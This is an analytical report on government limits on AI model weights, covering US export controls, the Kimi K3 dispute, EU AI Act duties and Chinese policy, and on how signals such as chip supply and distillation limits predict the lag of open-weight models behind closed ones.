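| Export ban on closed weights | Developers that keep their weights private | Transfers of weights to foreign companies and data centres |
| Limit on publishing weights | Developers that want to release a model openly | Everyone's ability to run new models |
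| Ban on using foreign open-weight models | Companies and hosts in one country | Legal use in that country |
| Review before release | Developers of new models | The release date |

A limit on publishing weights would affect diffusion most, because nobody can download weights that a developer never released. Ordinary users would hardly notice an export ban on closed weights, since they use closed models through a service.

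### Why timing matters

Anyone can copy published weights, and no authority knows where all the copies are. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, notes that this could make an outright US ban nearly impossible to enforce. A government could still stop large companies from hosting or selling a banned model, because it can inspect and fine them, but it could do much less about a hacker with a private copy.

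A limit on publishing works only for models whose weights have not been released, and the warning before a release can be short. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. American officials had no authority to stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model, so only Beijing could have prevented the release.

Each month of delay in banning the publication of model weights also raises the level of capability that stays permanently available. The frontier has recently gained about 14 ECI points a year. If open-weight models keep pace, delaying the ban by six months would leave people with models about seven points better than if it had been prompt.

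In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, found too little evidence either to justify restricting model weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended monitoring instead, partly by auditing closed models, whose abilities are a good guide to what open-weight models will be able to do later. The lag between closed and open-weight models would then give officials advance warning. The plan would work less well if developers kept their strongest models secret, unless the government could test those too.

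### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It contained the first US export control on model weights. BIS gave exporters until 15 May to comply.

Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's analysis, explains how the control worked. Developers would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS exempted all published weights, and also any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one. Since BIS used training compute as its measure of a model's power, the control applied roughly when

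*C* ≥ 10²⁶ and *C* ≥ *C*ₒ

where *C* is the closed model's training compute and *C*ₒ is that of the most powerful open-weight model. If someone had published a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, every closed model below that level would have become free to export. The reasoning was that restricting a closed model protects nothing once rivals can download an equally good one.

However, training compute is an imprecise measure of ability. Epoch AI estimates that the rule would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which scored higher with less compute. Open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5 also appeared to be much further behind in compute than in ability.

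BIS would normally have approved licences to export controlled weights to close allies and refused them for everyone else. Companies based in the United States or an allied country could keep weights without a licence in most other countries, but not China, if the site met strict security standards. BIS also claimed authority over closed models trained abroad on chips that depended on American technology. Gibson Dunn doubted that all foreign developers would know about this claim or submit to it.

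The rule's chip provisions reached much further. BIS required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, had almost unrestricted access.
- Most other countries, including Israel, Singapore and several NATO members, had a quota of 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s.
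- China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo remained largely cut off.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that some governments could double their quota to 100,000 chips, still less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. Approved data-centre companies in the middle group could get separate allowances, which BIS set about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. BIS was in effect trying to write this lag into law while still letting these countries build large AI data centres.

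The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule, and said that the rule had stifled American innovation. BIS did not remove the rule from the regulations until November 2026, but did not enforce it during those 18 months.

*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the exemptions made the control on weights largely symbolic, and notes that the threshold was about double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time. Models would soon have reached the threshold, since xAI released Grok 4 less than two months after the compliance date. But the control would still have done little to slow diffusion, because the rule did not restrict open weights and closed developers seldom share their weights with outsiders. Any slowdown from the rule would have come mostly from its chip quotas.

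### The order against Fable and Mythos

The Commerce Department order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 required an export licence before any foreign national could use them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented. The Diffusion Rule had controlled only weights, while this order covered using a model through a service.

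Whether using a model remotely counts as an export is disputed. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar point about AI, that a customer who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights.

The government's best reply may be that foreign users could distil the model. The Harvard essay argues by analogy that this possibility should not turn every answer into an export. When a company gives a foreign national in the United States the machine-readable version of a program, export rules do not treat this as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards to the source code. Distilling a model is also slow and incomplete.

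An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. A week later the department withdrew the order. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included looking for and addressing security problems. The order shows that officials can cut off a closed model within hours because one company controls every copy in use, but they could not have done the same to Kimi K3 after 27 July.

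### The dispute over Kimi K3

Kimi K3 revived an argument that American officials had already had in private. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), they considered four ways of restricting Chinese models in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could put several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could publish a warning about them.
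- The president could allow American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over supply chains against Chinese open-weight models, and it circulated draft rules for this.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. Some of them, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by July 2026, and Axios reported on 20 July that support for a ban was growing again. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, objected that the leading closed developers wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

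It is unclear how hard those developers were pushing. One anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had not taken part in any conversation with officials about banning Chinese open models. He spoke only for himself, and the source did not name the companies.

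Within days the administration shifted its criticism from open Chinese models to the way Moonshot had allegedly built one. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, defended open models and ordinary distillation but condemned secret copying on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies that did this.

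The Entity List might restrict Chinese models less than both sides assumed. It limits what American companies can supply to a listed company but doesn't limit what people can download from it. Someone who already had K3's weights would need nothing more from Moonshot. The listing could still discourage American hosts and business customers, who would worry about legal risk and stricter future rules.

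Technology companies also organised against restrictions. 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 25 companies and institutions, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and IBM, signed a letter supporting open weights. Google, xAI and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models.

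In September Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". That fairly describes the outcome but sounds too final, since no official announced a decision against a ban. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described policy on Chinese open models in August as "far from resolved". In mid-October, when there had still been no Entity List action over distillation, Zhou expected Washington to rely on narrower tools, including bans on government purchases and support for American open models.

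### Voluntary review before release

President Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026 providing for government testing of some advanced models before release. Officials described the resulting plan to AI companies on 4 August. Developers may give the government early access to test a model, up to 30 days before release according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

The plan covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Developers and officials may disagree about which models qualify, though people familiar with the plan expected it to include models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption for open models the next day.

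The exemption covers the releases that nobody can undo. It may partly reflect what officials could realistically achieve, since a voluntary scheme depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, and Moonshot has little reason to care about that.

*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the companies they might extend the plan to open-weight models. If the extension covered only American developers and testing took the full 30 days, American open-weight models could come out up to a month later. In December, these models were already about 84 days behind Chinese ones.

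### Congress in late 2026

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American open models. They warn that removing Chinese models later would take years.

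These proposals fall well short of a general ban. Most private companies could keep using Chinese models, though one that wanted federal contracts might drop them altogether to avoid running two systems. A committee report also has no legal force.

Of the bills before Congress in 2026, the Remote Access Security Act would most clearly widen the government's power over closed models. It would let BIS regulate remote access to anything already under export control, but it would not limit the publication of weights. The new authority could give an order like the one against Fable a firmer legal basis. Mayer Brown described the bill as pending in June, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

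Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. For an open-weight model, officials would have to do so before the developer published the weights.

### China

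The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so a limit imposed by Beijing would slow diffusion more than anything Washington has considered. China had no general ban on publishing weights in the second half of 2026, when Moonshot and Alibaba both released the weights of their best models.

Beijing could adapt its export controls to restrict the release of model weights. In August 2020 it added some AI technologies, including content recommendation algorithms, to its list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave the government a say in any sale of TikTok. Officials could try to treat publishing weights as an export because it makes them available abroad, but they have let the main developers publish openly for years.

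In its public statements in 2026, China did not announce a limit on releasing or exporting model weights. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Those standards could eventually include tests before publication, but the promise alone is weak evidence that they will. The Commerce Ministry's statements were about American accusations of distillation. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* calls the July statement the Chinese government's first direct response to the charge against Moonshot. The ministry threatened countermeasures in September but did not say they would involve Chinese models.

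Beijing also gains from open release, because foreign companies that build on Chinese models come to depend on Chinese developers. Chinese experts in the state-media report *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) present models like K3 as a challenge to an American technological monopoly. Beijing's interest in open release could change if a Chinese model took a clear lead or if officials came to fear its misuse at home.

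### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes binding rules on open-weight models but does not ban their publication. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must test it, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties cover all such models offered in the EU, including open-source ones, wherever the developer is based.

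The threshold is a tenth of the one in the Diffusion Rule, yet by Epoch AI's estimates several strong open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, fall below it. Larger models may exceed it. A common approximation for pretraining compute is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. The full name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 indicates that it uses 95 billion parameters per token, so it would cross the threshold at about 17.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for the much smaller V3 in 2024, so Qwen3.8 has probably crossed it. The European Commission can also apply the duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough.

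In August 2026, the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a company to withdraw or recall a model. A recall would stop official downloads and commercial hosting in the EU but could not remove private copies. The Act is therefore more likely to delay a release, or keep it out of Europe, than to reverse one.

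### The arguments for and against limits

Supporters of limits worry most about misuse, and GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox show that the danger is real. The case for urgent action against K3 was weaker, because British and American testers found it much worse at hacking than the leading closed models.

The other main reason for limits is to protect a national lead. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* describes earlier proposals for export controls, licensing and liability, which were partly a response to fears that published weights would help adversaries build better AI. This argument supports limits on American releases when American open-weight models are the best available. In late 2026, Chinese developers had better open-weight models, so they had less to gain from American ones.

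Opponents answer that limits would strengthen the companies that already lead. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition. A ban on Chinese models would remove most of the best open-weight models from the American market and leave customers more dependent on a few closed developers. Attackers would ignore the ban, but researchers would lose legal access to some of the strongest models whose full reasoning they can study.

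Some proposals fall between a ban and no regulation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* would let any model, open or closed, into the American market if it passed tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would let developers openly release more capable models as they showed that doing so was safe. Both plans would treat American and Chinese companies alike, but neither could stop a foreign developer from publishing a model that failed the safety requirements.

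Sytsma (2026) concludes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that export controls can delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently. In the long run, he argues, governments should focus on whatever turns a model's abilities into harm, which for a biological weapon might be the laboratory materials an attacker would need. On this view, limiting weights is worthwhile only if governments and defenders use the delay to prepare.

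### How often proposals became binding

The table lists the main US measures and proposals since January 2025 that were aimed at models rather than chips.

| Date | Measure or proposal | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Export control on closed weights | Issued, never enforced, withdrawn |
| 2025 | Entity List entries for Chinese AI developers | Dropped |
| 2025 | Official warning about Chinese AI developers | Dropped |
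| 2025 | Liability for companies that host Chinese models | Dropped |
| 2025 | Supply-chain rules against Chinese open-weight models | Dropped |
| June 2026 | Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Enforced for 18 days |
| July 2026 | Sanctions or Entity List entries over distillation | Threatened; no listings by mid-October |
| August 2026 | Review of closed models before release | Adopted, but voluntary |
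| August 2026 | Extension of that review to open-weight models | Under consideration when last reported |
| November 2026 | Limits on Chinese models in federal contracts and infrastructure | Recommended |

Only two of the ten became binding, and the government enforced only one of them. Neither restricted open weights. The true share that becomes binding may be even lower, because the four proposals dropped in 2025 became public only through anonymous sources who spoke to Axios, and others may have failed unreported. Reports that Washington is considering a ban are therefore weak evidence that one is coming. An order with a date and a named company deserves more attention, since the one against Anthropic took effect the day it was issued.

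## How the signals compare as predictors

A rumoured ban on open-weight models and a fall in chip deliveries both point to slower diffusion, but the rumour is much weaker evidence. The table compares all nine signals on the same five tests.

| Signal | Slows the spread itself? | Appears early? | Visible to outsiders? | False alarms | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer measured lag | No, it records a slowdown | No, it follows one | Yes, though few private tests cover open-weight models well | Some, from changes in tests or faulty hosting | None to consider, since the lag reflects every route |
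| Flattening prices | Only for paying users | No, access changes at once | Yes, price lists are public | Many, because prices pause between releases | Other hosts and cheaper models |
| Developers withholding weights | Only if no equal model is open | Yes, from launch day | Yes, release dates are public | Many, since Meta and Alibaba soon changed course | Rival open-weight developers |
| Models withheld from release | Probably, since rivals cannot query them | Yes, months before open models match them | Only if the developer announces them | Some, because safety delays end | Rivals' models of similar ability |
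| Hidden reasoning | Yes, mainly on long tasks | Yes, by about three months | Yes, customers notice | Many, as companies have other reasons to hide it | Summaries and the copier's own RL |
| Action against distillation | Probably, but by a disputed amount | Yes, by about three months | Partly, since companies count only what they detect | Some, because better detection looks like more copying | Resellers, less protected models and RL |
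| Chip controls | Yes, through fewer experiments and smaller runs | Yes, by three to seven months | Partly, since smuggling and rentals are hard to count | Many in the rules, fewer in actual supply | Rented, smuggled and Chinese chips |
| Rising RL compute | Possibly, if followers cannot reuse others' work | Yes, before training ends | Hardly, since budgets are private | Many, because costs rise for leaders too | Published methods and strong base models |
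| Government limits on weights | Yes, if they bind the right developers | Yes, though some orders take effect at once | Yes, once a government issues them | Very many, as most proposals fail | Foreign developers and existing copies |

Usable compute gives the best early warning. A fall in the number of chips that Chinese developers can buy, rent or smuggle affects all their work, and it happens months before they release weaker or later models. New limits on reasoning traces and distillation are the next best predictor. They also come early, but followers have more ways around them.

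One developer's decision to withhold weights ranks third as long as its rivals keep publishing. Withholding would rank first if Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all stopped publishing at about the same time, because nobody else publishes models as good. Rising RL costs could matter as much as chips, but outsiders have only rough estimates of them. Withheld models, flat prices and proposed laws rank last as warnings of a general slowdown. The measured lag is the best check on the other signals, but it comes too late to serve as a warning.

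This order applies to people who want to run or build models. For customers of AI services, prices and restricted releases matter most, and access can improve for one group while it worsens for the other. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) tracks which model performs best at each cost per task. An open-weight model was the best choice for 41% of budgets between 1% and 300% of GPT-5's cost in June, but for 3% by the end of October. Yet the lag of major open-weight models at release shrank from 95 days in July to 64 in November.

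Village's figure also exaggerates the change, because it leaves out any model that is a close second at every price. Open-weight models still held 5 of the 21 places on Village's price-performance frontier in October, down from 8 of 19 in June. The October count also ended four days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Time lags and score gaps

Followers can seem to be catching up on one scale but not on another. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leader that spends more on training every year with a follower whose budget stays fixed. Better chips and algorithms help both. On any test with a maximum score, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing because both approach the maximum. On a scale without a maximum, the gap normally lasts and may keep growing. It disappears only if scores rise more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm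 of compute, which is extremely slow.

A model that scores 98% makes twice as many mistakes as one that scores 99%. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. A customer who needs a rough draft may see no difference between the two models, while one who wants an agent to work alone for days may find only the better model useful.

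The time lag is less sensitive to the scale. Stretching or compressing a test's scores changes the size of the gap, but not the date on which the leader first reached the follower's level. Suppose both start level, and effective compute then grows by a factor of *b* a year for the leader and *a* for the follower. After *t* years, the follower's lag is

*t* × (1 − ln *a* / ln *b*)

If *b* is 10 and *a* is 4, the lag grows by almost five months every year, even on a test where both scores are approaching 100%. Researchers can measure the lag until the scores are too close to tell apart.

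The lag of real open-weight models has grown much less than this. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert calls it surprising that closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have. Followers' budgets have also grown, and they can learn from the leaders' work.

A leap at the frontier can also widen the score gap while copying continues as before. SCSP gives ECI scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. In the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report 174 for Fable 5.2, released five months after Fable 5. That rise of 11 points is equivalent to about 26 a year, up from an earlier pace of 14 a year. K3 was 5 points behind Fable 5 and is 16 behind Fable 5.2, but the gap grew only because Claude's score rose, and Moonshot had already replaced K3 as its best model.

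### Three events and the lags that followed

Measured lags did not grow after the most prominent restrictions. The table pairs each of three restrictions with a major open-weight release that followed it, and gives Raschka's figures for the lags.

| Event | Later open-weight release | Time between them | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hides o1-preview's reasoning, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 days | 130 days |
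| Meta withholds Muse Spark's weights, 8 April 2026 | Kimi K3, 27 July 2026 | 110 days | 95 days |
| Anthropic limits new accounts' use of reasoning records, 31 August 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | 65 days | 64 days |

The lag fell from 130 days to 64 as the restrictions accumulated, but this doesn't mean that they failed. Measuring a restriction's effect requires knowing how long the lag would have been without it. Without the restrictions, Kimi K3.1 Pro might still have been 64 days behind, or only 40, and the sequence of lags gives no reason to favour either possibility.

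OpenAI's o1 was a new kind of model, and OpenAI hid its reasoning traces from the start. DeepSeek had to work out how to train a reasoning model and do it without those traces, so its 130-day lag reflects both problems. The previous major release, Llama 3.1 405B, was only 71 days behind, but Meta did not have to reproduce a new training method in that time.

Meta's decision could have affected K3 only indirectly, since Moonshot had its own models and did not need Meta's weights. Moonshot may even have had more reason to publish once a large competitor had stopped publishing. K3 also benefited from eighteen months of progress in training methods after R1. Its shorter lag is therefore weak evidence of what users lost when Meta withheld its model.

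Anthropic's limits began only 65 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, too late to affect most of the model's training. By the release, the supply of chips, the frontier models and Moonshot's own methods had also changed.

The lag is also hard to interpret because it depends on when the leader releases its models. K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag is measured from the launch of Claude Fable 5.1. If Anthropic had tested Fable 5.1 for another 30 days, and no other closed model had reached that level first, the lag would have been 34 days with no change at Moonshot. Testing times vary by more than 30 days. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 was released 218 days after its training ended, and they estimate a delay of 114 days for Fable 5, assuming that Mythos finished training in mid-February.

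### How the signals affect one another

Chip limits make distillation more valuable. If a developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year, a threefold saving from copying is worth almost six months. If chip limits reduce that growth to fivefold a year, the same saving is worth

ln 3 / ln 5 ≈ 0.68 years

or just over eight months. A crackdown on distillation therefore does more harm to a developer that is already short of chips. The shortage also gives that developer a stronger reason to copy, so a rise in distillation could be a sign that chip controls are working.

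Hidden reasoning traces make a developer's own RL more valuable, since RL recovered much of the lost performance in OpenAI's experiment with student models, but RL needs compute. A developer can use extra chips to work around hidden traces, or use good traces to reduce the number of chips it needs, so restricting both at once makes each restriction harder to work around. Z.ai's reported delay to GLM-5.5 fits this pattern, because the anonymous source blamed both distillation safeguards and the new rule on overseas compute.

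Closing a model's weights can help competitors. State of AI argues that a company may protect its lead this way but lose developers and worldwide distribution to models built elsewhere. Investors also saw an opening, and Reflection AI, which presented itself as a Western answer to DeepSeek, raised $2 billion in October 2025. But a funded company still needs time to build a model, and more than a year later the best American open-weight model came from Amazon.

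Falling prices for closed models may eventually reduce the supply of open-weight models. Lambert expects Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of 2026, and thinks the effect on their models will appear three to nine months later. Cheap closed models would make the funding trouble more likely by taking paying customers from those developers. A price cut could therefore spread the use of AI now but leave fewer new open-weight models a year later.

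Signals can also hide each other. When closed developers hold back their best models for longer, the public lag shrinks, which can hide that open-weight developers are catching up more slowly.

### How much a signal should change the estimate

A signal's evidential weight is its probability if diffusion is slowing, divided by its probability if diffusion is not slowing:

*W* = *P*(signal | slowing) / *P*(signal | not slowing)

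A weight of 1 means the signal carries no information. Converting the initial probability to odds and multiplying by *W* gives the updated odds. An initial probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43.

The next table uses invented numbers to compare two signals. The noisy one is a new clause against copying in a leading company's terms of use. The stronger one is that open-weight models fall further behind frontier models on private tests and stay further behind over two release cycles.

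| Signal | Probability if slowing | Probability if not | Weight | Estimate if it appears | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New clause | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 34% | 29% |
| Longer private-test lag | 60% | 15% | 4 | 63% | 17% |

Whether or not the clause appears in the terms of use hardly changes the estimate, because lawyers revise those terms for many reasons. A longer lag on private tests more than doubles the estimate, and its absence nearly halves it. Someone with limited time can therefore follow private test results and ignore most changes in terms of use.

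Waiting for a second release cycle makes the lag more informative. The gap that Cloutier and colleagues measured moves in cycles, widening with each new kind of model, so a single long lag may only mean that a new cycle has begun. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar pattern in 2.2 billion downloads of open models, where a new technology first spreads influence among more developers and later concentrates it around the leaders of the next wave. Moonshot's last two flagship releases were 100 days apart, and two cycles of that length take more than six months.

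Disclosure of training data has been a noisy signal of whether open-weight models would fall further behind. In the download study, the share of models with any information about their training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Yet open-weight models went from taking nearly two years to match GPT-3 to trailing the frontier by a few months. The loss of information still makes it harder for others to build such models from scratch.

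### Counting the same evidence twice

If five companies added clauses against copying and each clause were an independent signal, together they would multiply the odds by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, raising the 30% estimate to 52%. But if all five companies were responding to one government warning, the five clauses would deserve little more weight than one, and the estimate should be near 34%.

For two signals *A* and *B*, the correct combined weight is

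*W*(*A*, *B*) = *W*(*A*) × *P*(*B* | *A*, slowing) / *P*(*B* | *A*, not slowing)

The last fraction measures what *B* adds once *A* is known. Suppose two private tests each show a longer lag, and each alone has a weight of 4. Multiplying the weights gives 16 and an estimate of 87%. But if both testers use the same hosting company, a faulty installation there could lower an open-weight model's score on both tests. After the first test shows a longer lag, the probability that the second does too might be 90% if diffusion is slowing and 75% if it is not. The second result then has a weight of only 1.2, and the estimate is 67%.

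Real private tests can also share errors, from hosting and from other sources. *How far behind are open models?*, which analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a growing lag, notes that OpenAI has access to most of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, and that companies with closed models receive the ARC-AGI questions through their own services during testing. Both could raise closed models' scores and exaggerate the lag. The analysis has about 110 data points, but many involve the same models and tests, so they provide much less evidence than 110 independent results would.

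The evidence on distillation also overlaps. Anthropic shares its findings with the US agencies, so their warning and Anthropic's count of exchanges are not independent. OpenAI limited reasoning traces within weeks of Anthropic, in response to the same threat. Z.ai's delay is closer to independent evidence because it concerns the effect of the limits rather than another company's decision to introduce them.

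### Published indicators

The best-developed official proposal, from NTIA's 2024 report, predates most of these events. It suggested that the US government track the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's appearance in leading closed models and its arrival in open-weight ones. For each risk, officials would choose leading indicators, a threshold for each, and possible responses if it is crossed. If officials set the thresholds in advance, they would be less likely to react to every rumour.

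What matters most to officials is how long open-weight developers will take to match today's closed models, which nobody can measure until it happens. Predicting it therefore requires looking at causes such as compute and access to reasoning traces, as well as the measured lag.

Mozilla regularly publishes a set of indicators that covers prices, usage and deployment as well as the lag. Its 2026 developer survey found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to tooling rather than capability. Mozilla also tracks the best model that fits on different hardware. In September, the best model for a single server scored 10 points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best for a single graphics chip was 23 points below. A capability can thus stop spreading even after the weights of a model that has it are public,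 and none of the nine signals measures this well.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for dashboards of leading indicators that go beyond compute and benchmark scores. It focuses on automated AI research, where useful measures include the rate of experiments and the share of code that AI agents write. Most of this information is private, so if agents start to speed up the leaders' research, outsiders may learn of it only when the lag grows.

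*The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a compound measure of how much power different groups have over AI. A compound measure would be easier to follow than nine signals, but it could hide the most important changes in diffusion. If cheaper services raised it by two points and fewer open releases lowered it by two, it would show no change, even though a hospital that needs its own copy of a model would be worse off.

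RAND adds a feedback loop that the nine signals mostly leave out. It models competing blocs by their AI technology, their use of it, and their hardware and capital. A leader that earns money and experience from wide use can reinvest both until its rivals can no longer catch up. Lambert describes one way this could happen, in which companies use RL to train agents on real customers' problems. Developers of open-weight models learn less from customers who use downloaded copies or other companies' services, so wide use helps them less. A growing advantage on customers' work, without a similar advantage on public tests, would be an early sign of this loop.

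### Published forecasts

The forecasts made in mid-2026 disagree partly because they predict different things. Dborin's linear trend put the lag at zero by 3 December 2026, but it failed on the index that Raschka used. FutureSearch (2026) gave a 35 to 45% chance that an open-weight model would briefly lead a major index in 2027, but a 13% chance that one would lead for at least a quarter of the year. By these figures, an open-weight model that reached first place would have about a one-in-three chance of holding it for at least 91 days in total. FutureSearch puts the median lead at about seven weeks.

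FutureSearch made this forecast before Kimi K3 came out, when GLM-5.2 was still the best open-weight model. The forecast also provides little information about a moderate slowdown, because an open-weight model fails to reach first place whether it is three months behind or six.

Lambert's forecast is closer to the question of diffusion. He expects the American closed developers to pull clearly ahead, while open-weight developers keep up on established benchmarks. This supports giving more weight to private tests and practical work than to public scores. But he doesn't expect changes in distillation to decide the outcome, whereas the ranking here puts them second. He gives more importance to funding, which is not among the nine signals. Funding should be ranked near chips, because a developer without money cannot rent them.

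It will be hard to tell from the lag alone who is right. If funding trouble begins in late 2026, its effects should appear between early and late 2027, just as developers start to release models trained under the new limits on chips and reasoning traces. All three pressures would also probably hurt independent companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai more than Alibaba. The type of task may be a better guide, because a shortage of money should slow progress in most skills, while the loss of reasoning traces should do the most damage on long tasks.
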